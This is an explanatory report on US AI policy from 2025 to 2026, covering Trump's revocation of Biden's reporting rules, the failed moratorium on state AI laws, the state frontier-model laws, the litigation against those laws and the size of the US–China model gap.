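# The Trump administration's light-touch AI policy and the pressures towards regulation

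## What the light-touch policy is and who can change it

Since January 2025, President Donald Trump's administration has held that the United States should develop artificial intelligence (AI) with as few binding federal rules as possible. This light-touch policy relies on existing laws, such as those against fraud, and on voluntary commitments by companies. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of American companies build. Trump and his officials set out the policy in executive orders (presidential instructions to federal agencies) and published plans. Congress has never voted it into law, so it was quick to adopt and most of it is easy to reverse.

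### What Biden required and Trump withdrew

The policy replaced a fairly modest set of duties. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In it, he directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered large models, trained on broad data, that performed well at tasks posing a serious security risk or could easily be modified to do so. Such tasks included helping a novice make a biological weapon and automatically finding and exploiting software flaws.

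A company with such a model had to tell the government how it was training the model, how it was protecting that work from attack, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it run), and how well those weights were guarded. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Until Commerce settled on a better definition, the reporting duty for models applied to those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences.

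These rules required companies to report, but not to wait for permission before releasing a model. Government testing was voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, agreed to give a new federal AI Safety Institute early access to their models. Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026), a commentary hostile to Trump, recalls that some investors saw the policy very differently. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who went on to back Trump, predicted a tyranny beyond anything that communists or fascists had imagined. Trump used milder language in a later order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which called Biden's approach an "attempt to paralyze this industry". Neither description fits a reporting requirement well, though critics could reasonably fear that reports would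 lead to licences.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, in an order that also cancelled many others; the legal database Counsel Stack records the revocation. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This second order dealt mainly with what remained after the repeal, though people often credit it with the repeal itself. It placed no duty on any company. In it, Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "dominance" in AI. He also gave his budget office 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and asked for an action plan within 180 days.

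The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July 2025. It lists 90 actions for federal agencies, by the count of AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*. On regulation, officials proposed to ask businesses which federal rules hindered them and then to revise or repeal those rules. They also wanted to reopen any investigation or settlement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, if it put an undue burden on AI. Agencies were to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" before awarding AI funding, although officials promised in the same passage not to interfere with "prudent" state laws, a term they did not define.

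The plan called for faster construction of infrastructure. Data centres would get sites on federal land and exemptions from some environmental reviews, and power plants due to close would stay open to keep the grid stable. The administration also wanted to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software while keeping advanced chips from rivals. To restrict rivals' access, it proposed more regulation. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as archived in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, includes new controls on the components of chipmaking machines, checks on where exported chips are, and tariffs on allies who supply a country with what America has stopped selling it.

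So the administration regulated companies that build models in the United States lightly, but was much stricter at the border. Officials also always had some concern about what the models could do. In the plan, they conceded that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and they gave the government the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

### The case for few rules, and the objections

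Supporters argue that regulation would give China the lead, and they also cite how rules become outdated, the laws already in force and who bears the cost of compliance.

Rules about a fast-moving technology go out of date. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, warned G7 ministers in Montréal against sweeping new rule books and outdated oversight frameworks, Fox News reported. Biden's threshold, for example, used the amount of computing in training as a stand-in for the dangerous abilities that concern lawmakers. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold covers fewer and fewer of the models it was meant for.

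A law can let an agency set the number. Biden told Commerce to redefine the thresholds and then update them regularly, with 10²⁶ as a stopgap. The supporters' argument is therefore good against writing technical detail into statute, but much weaker against letting an agency set it. Without written rules, officials improvised in 2026. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Politico report that executives at frontier companies considered the administration's case-by-case oversight more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. Executives have their own interest in predictable treatment, but they are also the people the policy was supposed to help. Even Kratsios conceded, in the same Montréal speech, that AI's benefits would not arrive in full through "complete de-regulation".

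One argument for the light-touch policy is that existing laws already apply to AI, so fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud. Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, say there is no AI exception to existing law and point out that state attorneys general from New Jersey to California have read their own fraud, discrimination and consumer-protection statutes this way. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress create no new federal body to regulate AI and let existing agencies handle its uses in the fields they know. Kratsios gave medical diagnostics as an example when he told a House subcommittee that "one-size-fits-all regulation" was the wrong approach, according to IAPP's *How OSTP's Kratsios views future of US AI legislation, NIST's role*.

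This works best for harms that fall within one sector and that a court can put right afterwards. Frontier models belong to no sector. If one helped someone attack a power grid, criminal law would punish the attacker, but no existing regulator has the job of checking beforehand whether the model could do it. Turner Lee (2025), a Brookings Institution scholar, raised broader concerns of this sort in testimony to Congress, including lost jobs, discrimination and errors that nobody can repair. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that the White House recommendations contain little on frontier risks beyond a request that security agencies understand and plan for them.

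The administration's own proposals are also hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law is enough. It asked Congress for new duties on AI services that children are likely to use, including age checks and features to reduce the risk of self-harm. It also asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers when a third party uses a model unlawfully, which would remove some of the existing law that is supposed to be enough.

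The best-known statement about cost came from Vice President JD Vance at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Most of the speech rebuked European regulators, as Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported in *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*. But Vance also argued, in the recording on Dailymotion, that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, the government should ask whether they serve the public or the incumbent. A start-up can't hire as many lawyers as a large company can. Kratsios applied the point to state laws in January 2026, when he testified that well-funded firms are the best able to work within a patchwork of state rules, as covered in Tech Policy Press' *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*.

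Whether the cost argument holds depends on whom a rule covers. Biden's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ training operations excluded small firms almost by definition. A top AI chip of 2023 performed roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second in training, so a run of that size took about 70 million chip-hours, or around $140 million at $2 an hour. A firm that can spend that much can also afford to file a report. The cost argument is much stronger against fifty different state laws that reach every business using AI. Even then, it favours a single national rule over many state ones and leaves open how strict the national rule should be. Some supporters of the light-touch policy accept this. Thierer (2025), of the free-market R Street Institute, urged Congress to set a national framework promptly. The CSET analysts suspected that the White House would rather see Congress bar states from regulating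 AI development and then not regulate it either.

Uncertainty can favour large firms too. The White House believes that training models on copyrighted material is legal but wants to leave the question to the courts. The Cato scholars object to this approach because the biggest developers already hold vast stores of data, while newcomers must wait years to learn what they may use. A clear rule on copyright would therefore help start-ups.

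### Who can change the policy

The president can change the policy fastest. An executive order takes effect without a vote in Congress, and it can direct what agencies review, what they buy and how they use powers that the law already gives them. It cannot create new law or spend money that Congress has not provided. Biden could demand reports from private companies only because the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defence. Without such a statute, a president can only ask companies to cooperate. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models encourages developers to give the government 30 days' access before release, and Defense One (2026) reported that the order forbids agencies to impose licensing.

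Any later president can revoke an executive order with a signature. Biden's order on AI lasted less than fifteen months, and another on AI infrastructure, which he signed six days before leaving office, had been revoked by July of that year. Trump's orders can be revoked just as easily. Trump could also change course himself, because the statutes he has chosen to use sparingly would also let him act severely. The clearest example is export controls, the federal powers to restrict the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreigners, which his administration used against Anthropic in June 2026.

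Federal agencies such as the Commerce Department and the FTC can also write, enforce or drop rules within limits set by Congress. Much of the Action Plan consists of instructions to drop some of these rules. Such changes are less visible than a presidential order, and a formal regulation usually takes longer to make or repeal because the agency must first publish a proposal and consider comments.

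Only Congress can impose broad new duties that outlast a presidency. A bill must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate in the same form. In the Senate it normally needs cloture, a vote by 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. If the president vetoes the bill, it becomes law only if two-thirds of those voting in each chamber vote to override him. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, but a bare majority is enough to pass an ordinary bill only in the House. To regulate AI against Trump's wishes, they would need many Republican votes.

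Congress can also limit what the states may do through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A president cannot preempt state laws by order alone, so Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws led to a request for legislation. Without preemption, states are free to regulate AI. All 50 introduced AI bills in 2025 and 38 enacted at least one, according to WCBM's *White House continues its push to advance AI action plan*. Because a developer generally sells the same model across the country, a demanding law in one large state can affect the model sold in every state.

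Courts act only when someone sues, but can then overrule any of the others. A judge can strike down an agency rule that goes beyond its statute, or a state law that conflicts with a federal one. The CSET analysts expected some states to challenge a preemption law if Congress passed it. Courts also decide how existing laws apply to new technology, so a ruling that training on copyrighted books is illegal would bind AI companies regardless of what Trump preferred.

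### Main events, January 2025 to December 2026

- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's Executive Order 14110.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179 and asks for an AI action plan.
- 11 February 2025: Vance attacks "excessive regulation" of AI in Paris.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate votes 99–1, a tally given by the National Law Review, to remove from a budget bill the state-law moratorium, a proposed ban on states enforcing their own AI laws for a set period.
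- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes the AI Action Plan.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365, aimed at state AI laws.
- 20 March 2026: The White House sends Congress its legislative recommendations.
- June 2026: Trump orders a voluntary pre-release review of frontier models, and his administration uses export controls against Anthropic.
- 29 September 2026: Six AI companies sign the Joint Commitment, a non-binding safety accord, at the White House.
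- Autumn 2026: A group of officials, the AI task force, takes on the job of recommending AI policy to Trump.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both chambers of the next Congress.
- Early December 2026: Trump still relies on voluntary commitments, a month before the new Congress sits.

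## The attempt to override state AI laws, and the Republicans who resisted

With few federal rules on AI, the states wrote their own. Trump's allies in Congress tried to stop them, first through a budget bill in the summer of 2025 and then through a defence bill later that year. Republican dissenters helped defeat the first attempt, and the second also failed. Trump then turned to lawsuits and federal grants, which he could use without Congress. A year later these had achieved little in court, though pressure from the White House had stopped some Republican legislators.

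### The moratorium in the budget bill

On 22 May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass what Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill, a package of tax and spending changes. *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* (Sullivan, 2025) pointed out that the moratorium on state AI laws was in a section on modernising federal IT. It would have barred state and local governments from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years. The last term covered much more than chatbots, including software that screens job applicants. The law firm Proskauer described the provision as an attempt to prohibit nearly all state and local regulation of AI.

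Supporters chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, under a procedure called reconciliation, so they would need no Democratic votes. But a reconciliation bill may contain only provisions that affect federal spending or revenue, and a plain ban on state laws affects neither. Fortune (2025) reported that Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, supported the ban because "AI doesn't understand state borders", but was unsure that it could get through Senate procedure.

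Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal money. He first proposed excluding states that regulated AI from BEAD, a $42 billion programme for building broadband. According to Insurance Journal (2025), a revised version applied the condition only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure.

Democrats doubted that the change made much difference. In an analysis published by the Senate Commerce Committee, they argued that the bill let officials cancel BEAD awards and reissue them with the AI condition attached. On their reading, the new fund, though only 1.2% the size of the programme, would give the administration leverage over all $42.45 billion. Cruz said the condition covered only the new money. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on what a reconciliation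 bill may contain, was still reviewing the question on 27 June.

Two days later Cruz reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had planned an amendment to remove the moratorium. They cut it to five years and exempted state laws that protect children online or stop people from copying someone's name, image or voice. Blackburn said she was pleased that the deal would not "decimate the progress states like Tennessee have made" (Axios, 2025). Tennessee had passed the ELVIS Act, a 2024 law against AI imitations of singers' voices.

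Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* reported that even an exempt law could not impose an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. One critic, in comments collected on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, observed that nearly all the burden of a law like the ELVIS Act falls on AI companies, so a court could easily call it disproportionate. In the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, warned that parents and school districts suing social media companies would have to prove that the laws they relied on passed the same test. The critics were probably right about the wording, since a law written specifically about AI can hardly avoid burdening AI more than anything else. The exemption Blackburn had negotiated might therefore not have covered the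 laws she cared about.

She abandoned the deal the next day. She and Cantwell, supported by Democrat Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins, offered an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). Particle.news' *Senate Votes 99-1 to Restore State Authority Over AI Regulation* names Thom Tillis of North Carolina as the only senator to vote against it.

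That tally greatly exaggerates the support for state regulation. Cruz voted to remove his own provision once he had lost. According to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, he blamed China, California's governor, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", and did not mention the many Republican officials who had also opposed him. The margin for keeping the provision was much tighter. Republicans held 53 Senate seats and had Vance to break a tie, so they could lose three votes but not four if every Democrat opposed them. The Texas Tribune listed four Republicans among the most ardent opponents: Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin.

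### Why Republicans objected

The largest group of Republican opponents, mostly outside Washington, defended the right of states to govern themselves. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, counts legislators from all 50 states, 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the moratorium's opponents. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, led the governors' protest. Some of the opposition was principled, but states also stood to lose laws and money. Axios (2025) found Republicans who valued their own states' AI rules and disliked putting popular internet grants at risk. In Texas, Cruz's home state, Governor Greg Abbott had just signed a broad AI law that would probably have endangered the state's share of the new fund.

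In 2026, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed an AI "Bill of Rights" that would give parents control over their children's use of companion chatbots. Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker of the Florida House, refused to advance it because Trump wanted the federal government to regulate AI. DeSantis answered that the federal government was not doing so (Levy, 2026, *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, Associated Press).

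Blackburn mainly wanted to protect children and Tennessee's musicians, who are important to the state's economy. She did not oppose preemption in principle. She had accepted a five-year moratorium, and when she withdrew her support, she said Congress should pass its own protections for children and privacy online before it blocked state laws. A federal bill with strong enough protections might therefore win her vote even if it overrode state laws.

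Hawley and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, objected to the power that AI gives a few companies over working people. Bannon campaigned against the moratorium on his podcast and predicted that AI would wipe out entry-level office jobs for people in their twenties. In November 2025, Hawley and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed that large employers report layoffs caused by AI, and Hawley later opened an investigation of OpenAI. The Markup (2025) reported that Republican dissenters in the Senate had raised concerns about lost jobs, deepfakes (realistic AI-made impersonations) and states' rights.

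These groups could agree to block a federal ban on state laws, but they would not necessarily vote for federal regulation. A governor who objects because of states' rights has the same reason to resist a strict federal law that overrides his own. Hawley's objection threatens the light-touch policy more, because weak rules leave the companies just as powerful whether they are federal or state.

### What the state laws require

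After the attempt to override their AI laws through the budget bill failed, the states continued to legislate. Two large Democratic states wrote laws for developers of frontier models. Colorado instead addressed the use of software to make decisions about people, then largely retreated.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Colorado: SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of similar size | Businesses that use automated systems in important decisions about people, and the developers that supply them |
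| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Tell people when software will influence a decision; offer human review if the result goes against them |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $20,000 per violation |
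| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

Under SB 53, a company's safety framework must explain how it checks whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what it will do about the risks it finds. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. It does not set a level of safety that models must meet or require state permission to release one. A company could therefore comply with a weak framework, as long as it published and followed it.

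New York's law grew out of a bill by Alex Bores, a state legislator whose congressional primary later drew a great deal of AI money. It sets up an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Mondaq, a legal news site, suggests that New York and California together could create a de facto national standard. Illinois legislators went further in 2026, voting almost unanimously to make developers hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own policies. In mid-June, that bill was awaiting action by Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat.

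Trump's officials used Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, as their chief example of state overreach. It was much more demanding than the law that replaced it. Businesses that used AI in "consequential" decisions, such as who gets a job or a mortgage, had to avoid "algorithmic discrimination". They also needed a written policy for managing risk and a detailed impact assessment. Industry and the state's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, objected. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026 and then, in May, replaced it before it took effect.

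Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) describes how the new law differs from the old one. The new law imposes no special duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, so the state's ordinary anti-discrimination law applies instead. It no longer requires risk policies or impact assessments. A developer is not liable if a customer discriminates by using its software in a way it never intended. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and a business normally gets 60 days to correct a violation, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

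The replacement is broader in one respect. It covers any technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce an output that materially influences a covered decision, while the old law covered AI systems. An old-fashioned credit-scoring formula could therefore be covered. Legislators tried to limit the law's reach with exemptions for routine administration, advertising, fraud prevention and spreadsheets that need human analysis.

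### Whether fifty sets of rules burden developers

Supporters of preemption are mostly wrong about the frontier laws when they say that fifty different sets of rules would be too much for AI companies, especially start-ups. A start-up with less than $500 million in annual revenue is exempt from the main duties in California, and the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same as Biden's, already excludes nearly all start-ups. For the smallest company subject to all the duties, California's largest fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

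The two frontier laws also impose largely the same requirements. A developer can use most of one safety framework in both states, and it can meet both reporting deadlines by reporting every incident within New York's 72 hours, or sooner where California requires it. The Illinois audit would add work but would not conflict with either law. Serious problems would arise if states imposed incompatible requirements on the model itself.

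A better objection to these laws is that legislators in two states are in effect making policy for the other 48, whose voters did not elect them. That is a good reason for Congress to adopt a national standard, but it does not support the 2025 moratorium, which would have blocked state laws without replacing them with federal rules.

The argument is stronger for laws about how businesses use AI. Colorado lets people request human review of decisions that go against them, and California lets them opt out of automated decisions. Connecticut has its own rules for hiring, while Texas prohibits AI discrimination only if it is intentional. A small company that recruits in all four states has to learn four laws or follow the strictest parts of each. Still, much of the compliance cost falls on employers, banks and landlords rather than on the developers preemption is supposed to free. Several states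 have also chosen lighter rules without being forced to. Utah narrowed its disclosure law in 2025, and Virginia's governor vetoed an AI bill that year because he thought it was too burdensome.

A third kind of law is spreading quickly. In the first half of 2026, Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon passed restrictions on chatbots, especially on how they interact with children, according to Levy. Small companies make chatbots too, so differences between these laws could well hurt start-ups. But Trump has promised to leave child-safety laws alone, so a good part of the patchwork would remain even if Congress gave him the preemption he wants.

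### The defence bill and the December order

In late 2025, Republicans tried again to pass the moratorium, this time by seeking to add it to the defence bill. Congress passes this bill every year, which makes it tempting to attach proposals that would fail on their own. But the bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the moratorium's supporters would have had to win over Democrats as well as dissenting Republicans. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, judged this effort even less successful than the first.

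Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In the text printed by the Federal Register (2025), he complained of 50 different regulatory regimes, of state laws that force "ideological bias" into models, and of states that regulate beyond their own borders. He gave his officials several ways to attack such laws:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create a litigation task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court.
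- The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- States on that list would lose part of their broadband money, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies were to consider withholding grants unless a state agreed not to enforce its AI laws.
- The FTC had to explain when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, had to consider a national disclosure standard.
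- White House advisers were to draft a law for Congress that would preempt the states.

The order also contains exemptions, though people often describe them too broadly. Trump told his advisers not to ask Congress to preempt state laws on child safety, data centres (apart from general permitting reform) or a state government's own use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the proposed legislation, so the order does not stop the litigation task force from suing over a child-safety law.

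None of this suspended any state law, as ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explained to companies. The government's best legal arguments were also uncertain. LawAI, a legal research institute, identifies two that the order suggests. The first relies on the dormant commerce clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far states may interfere with trade across their borders. The second is that existing federal regulations already preempt the state laws. The second argument is awkward for an administration with a light-touch policy, because it has few AI regulations that a state law could conflict with.

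### What became of the order in 2026

The first big lawsuit came from a company, Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, which sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over its original law. The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Government lawyers relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado was making companies prevent unintentional differences in results between races and sexes, while permitting some discrimination meant to increase "diversity".

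No judge ruled on that argument. The court paused enforcement because Colorado seemed likely to replace the law, which it soon did. Arnold & Porter count the lawsuit and Trump's order among the pressures surrounding the negotiations. Federal pressure probably helped to end the law, but Colorado's legislators had been trying to amend it since early 2025, well before the lawsuit or the order.

In August the department took xAI's side again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nude images. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that government lawyers had filed a statement of interest, a way to support one side without joining the case. The White House had earlier said it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children, which Minnesota's ban appears to be.

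The threat to withhold broadband money has had even less effect. The broadband programme had about $21 billion left over after construction costs, which states hoped to spend on things like training people to use the internet. Federal officials were due to say by 11 March which states might lose their share, but Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported that they had postponed the announcement. Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* later said it was still unclear how the Commerce Department would enforce the AI condition.

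In September officials set aside some of the $21 billion for homes and businesses that still lacked a connection. Neenan (2026) reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* that further guidance was not coming soon. Six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, were still pressing for it at the end of the month, according to Keith (2026) in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*. States without AI laws were waiting too, so a state had little to gain by repealing its AI law.

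The Commerce Department also missed its March deadline for the list of onerous laws and had not published it by late April, as Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) noted. This delayed the FCC too, because its 90-day period to begin work starts only when the list is published.

On 1 July, almost four months late, the FTC proposed a policy statement based on the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The FTC argued that a state law may push developers to alter a model's truthful answers, that the altered answers deceive users, and that the federal ban therefore overrides the state law. It applied this argument even to Colorado's weaker replacement law, reasoning that liability for discrimination could still tempt developers to alter outputs.

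The flaw is that a company can obey both laws by telling users what it has done. The FTC partly admitted this in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which says that truthful statements about a model's aims might avert the deception. Moriarty, a lawyer who advised the FTC's chair under Biden, thinks the agency can then argue only that state laws obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve, which is a vaguer claim. Andrew Ferguson, the current chair, called that doctrine "incoherent" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. The agency took comments until 31 July, and even a final statement would not bind a judge.

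Informal pressure has worked better, at least on Republicans. When Utah legislators considered a bill modelled on the California and New York laws, the White House wrote in a one-sentence memo that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill stalled. Trump's wishes also helped stop DeSantis's proposal in Florida. Democratic states had much less reason to listen, and not every Republican state did. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that state legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and some of the sponsors were Republicans.

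Congress could still settle the matter. On 20 March the White House sent it four pages of recommendations, which Axios judged closer to a list of priorities than a plan. In June a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would bar states from regulating AI model development for three years, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported. Leading members of both parties criticised it.

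The states themselves have started asking for federal rules. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate AI development immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). Without waiting for Congress, eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* notes that they sued under their ordinary laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, the kind of existing law the administration says the country should rely on.

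## Competition with China as a reason not to regulate

A single national law would end the patchwork of state rules. But supporters of the light-touch policy have another objection, which applies to federal and state rules alike: regulation would hand the lead in AI to China. The argument has four premises:

1. The American lead is small.
2. Rules slow American companies down.
3. China will not slow down in return.
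4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harms that rules prevent.

The argument is a good reason to reject a particular rule only if all four premises are true of that rule. The American lead is small, but a well-designed review would use up little of it, and China already requires its own developers to undergo government checks. The administration has also weakened the argument by letting Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell some of its chips to Chinese companies.

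### How far behind Chinese models are

Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that the best of these, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier on 3 December 2026. He counted from the day a publicly available closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, first matched Kimi's score. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. China therefore leads in open-weight models, although the administration exempts American ones from its pre-release review.

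The size of the gap depends on the date and on the tests used. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that. In April, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to Biden's AI Safety Institute, tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model was about two months behind by the developer's own figures, but CAISI (2026) found a gap of eight months. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and some were not public, so developers could not easily prepare for them. DeepSeek's model scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions, close to the 96% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 44% on a private test of translating programs into other programming languages, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

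In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) found a short gap between Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 and the US frontier on an index that gives most weight to coding and agent tasks, and a longer gap on an index from the research group Epoch AI that accounts for how hard each test is. The gap in hacking skill is wider still. When the American and British governments tested Kimi K3 in July, it scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) puts the hacking gap at about six months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached a similar figure for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

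| Chinese model | Tests | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, from mathematics to hacking | 8 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Mostly coding and agent tasks | 1–2 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch AI's general index | 4–5 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | Hacking | About 6 | Council on Foreign Relations |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General progress index | 3 | Raschka |

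News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller. Business Today (2026) reported that the top American model led by just 2.7% in March 2026, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. But a few per cent can represent months of work. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 8% below the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, which was a three-month gap.

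These estimates all cover the past, but a government worried about the race also wants to know how long China will take to match today's best model. In July, scaling01 forecast that Chinese companies would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in late December, more than eight months after its April launch. That forecast now looks slightly too slow, because by early November Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index, and scaling01 had rated Fable 5 about level with Mythos Preview.

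The American lead over China in AI is roughly three to eight months, though American companies may have better unreleased models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and never by less than four, so the short lead is not a sudden crisis.

### What a 30-day review would cost

American companies have kept their lead over China under existing rules, including California's law on frontier models, which has been in force since January 2026. They might have been further ahead without that law, but that is hard to know. A worked example is more useful, because how far a rule sets a company back depends heavily on when the delay comes and what the company can do in the meantime.

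Suppose American models are 90 days ahead of Chinese ones, and American companies release a better model every 120 days. Suppose the government then starts reviewing each model for 30 days before release, the period in Trump's June 2026 order, while Chinese developers continue at the same pace.

| How the review works | Delay it adds | Lead after one model | Lead after three models |
|---|---|---|---|
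| One model only | 30 days, once | 60 days | 90 days |
| Every model, while work on the next one continues | 30 days each | 60 days | 60 days |
| Every model, while work on the next one stops | 30 days each, adding up | 60 days | 0 days |
| Every model, alongside 20 days of the company's own tests | 10 days each | 80 days | 80 days |
| Every model, alongside 30 days or more of the company's own tests | None | 90 days | 90 days |

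A single review delays one model by a month, and the next model arrives on schedule. If every model is reviewed but work on the next one continues during the review, every release comes a month late, so the lead over China shrinks once, from 90 days to 60, and stays there. The lead runs out only if the company stops work on its next model during each review. Its development cycle then grows from 120 days to 150, and China catches up after three models, or about 15 months.

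A review before release delays sales but gives a company little reason to stop developing AI, because its researchers can still use the new model and train its successor. Much of the review can also overlap with the company's own testing. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company launched it on 7 April. If staff had the same version that was launched, a 30-day review could have fitted inside those 42 days without delaying the launch.

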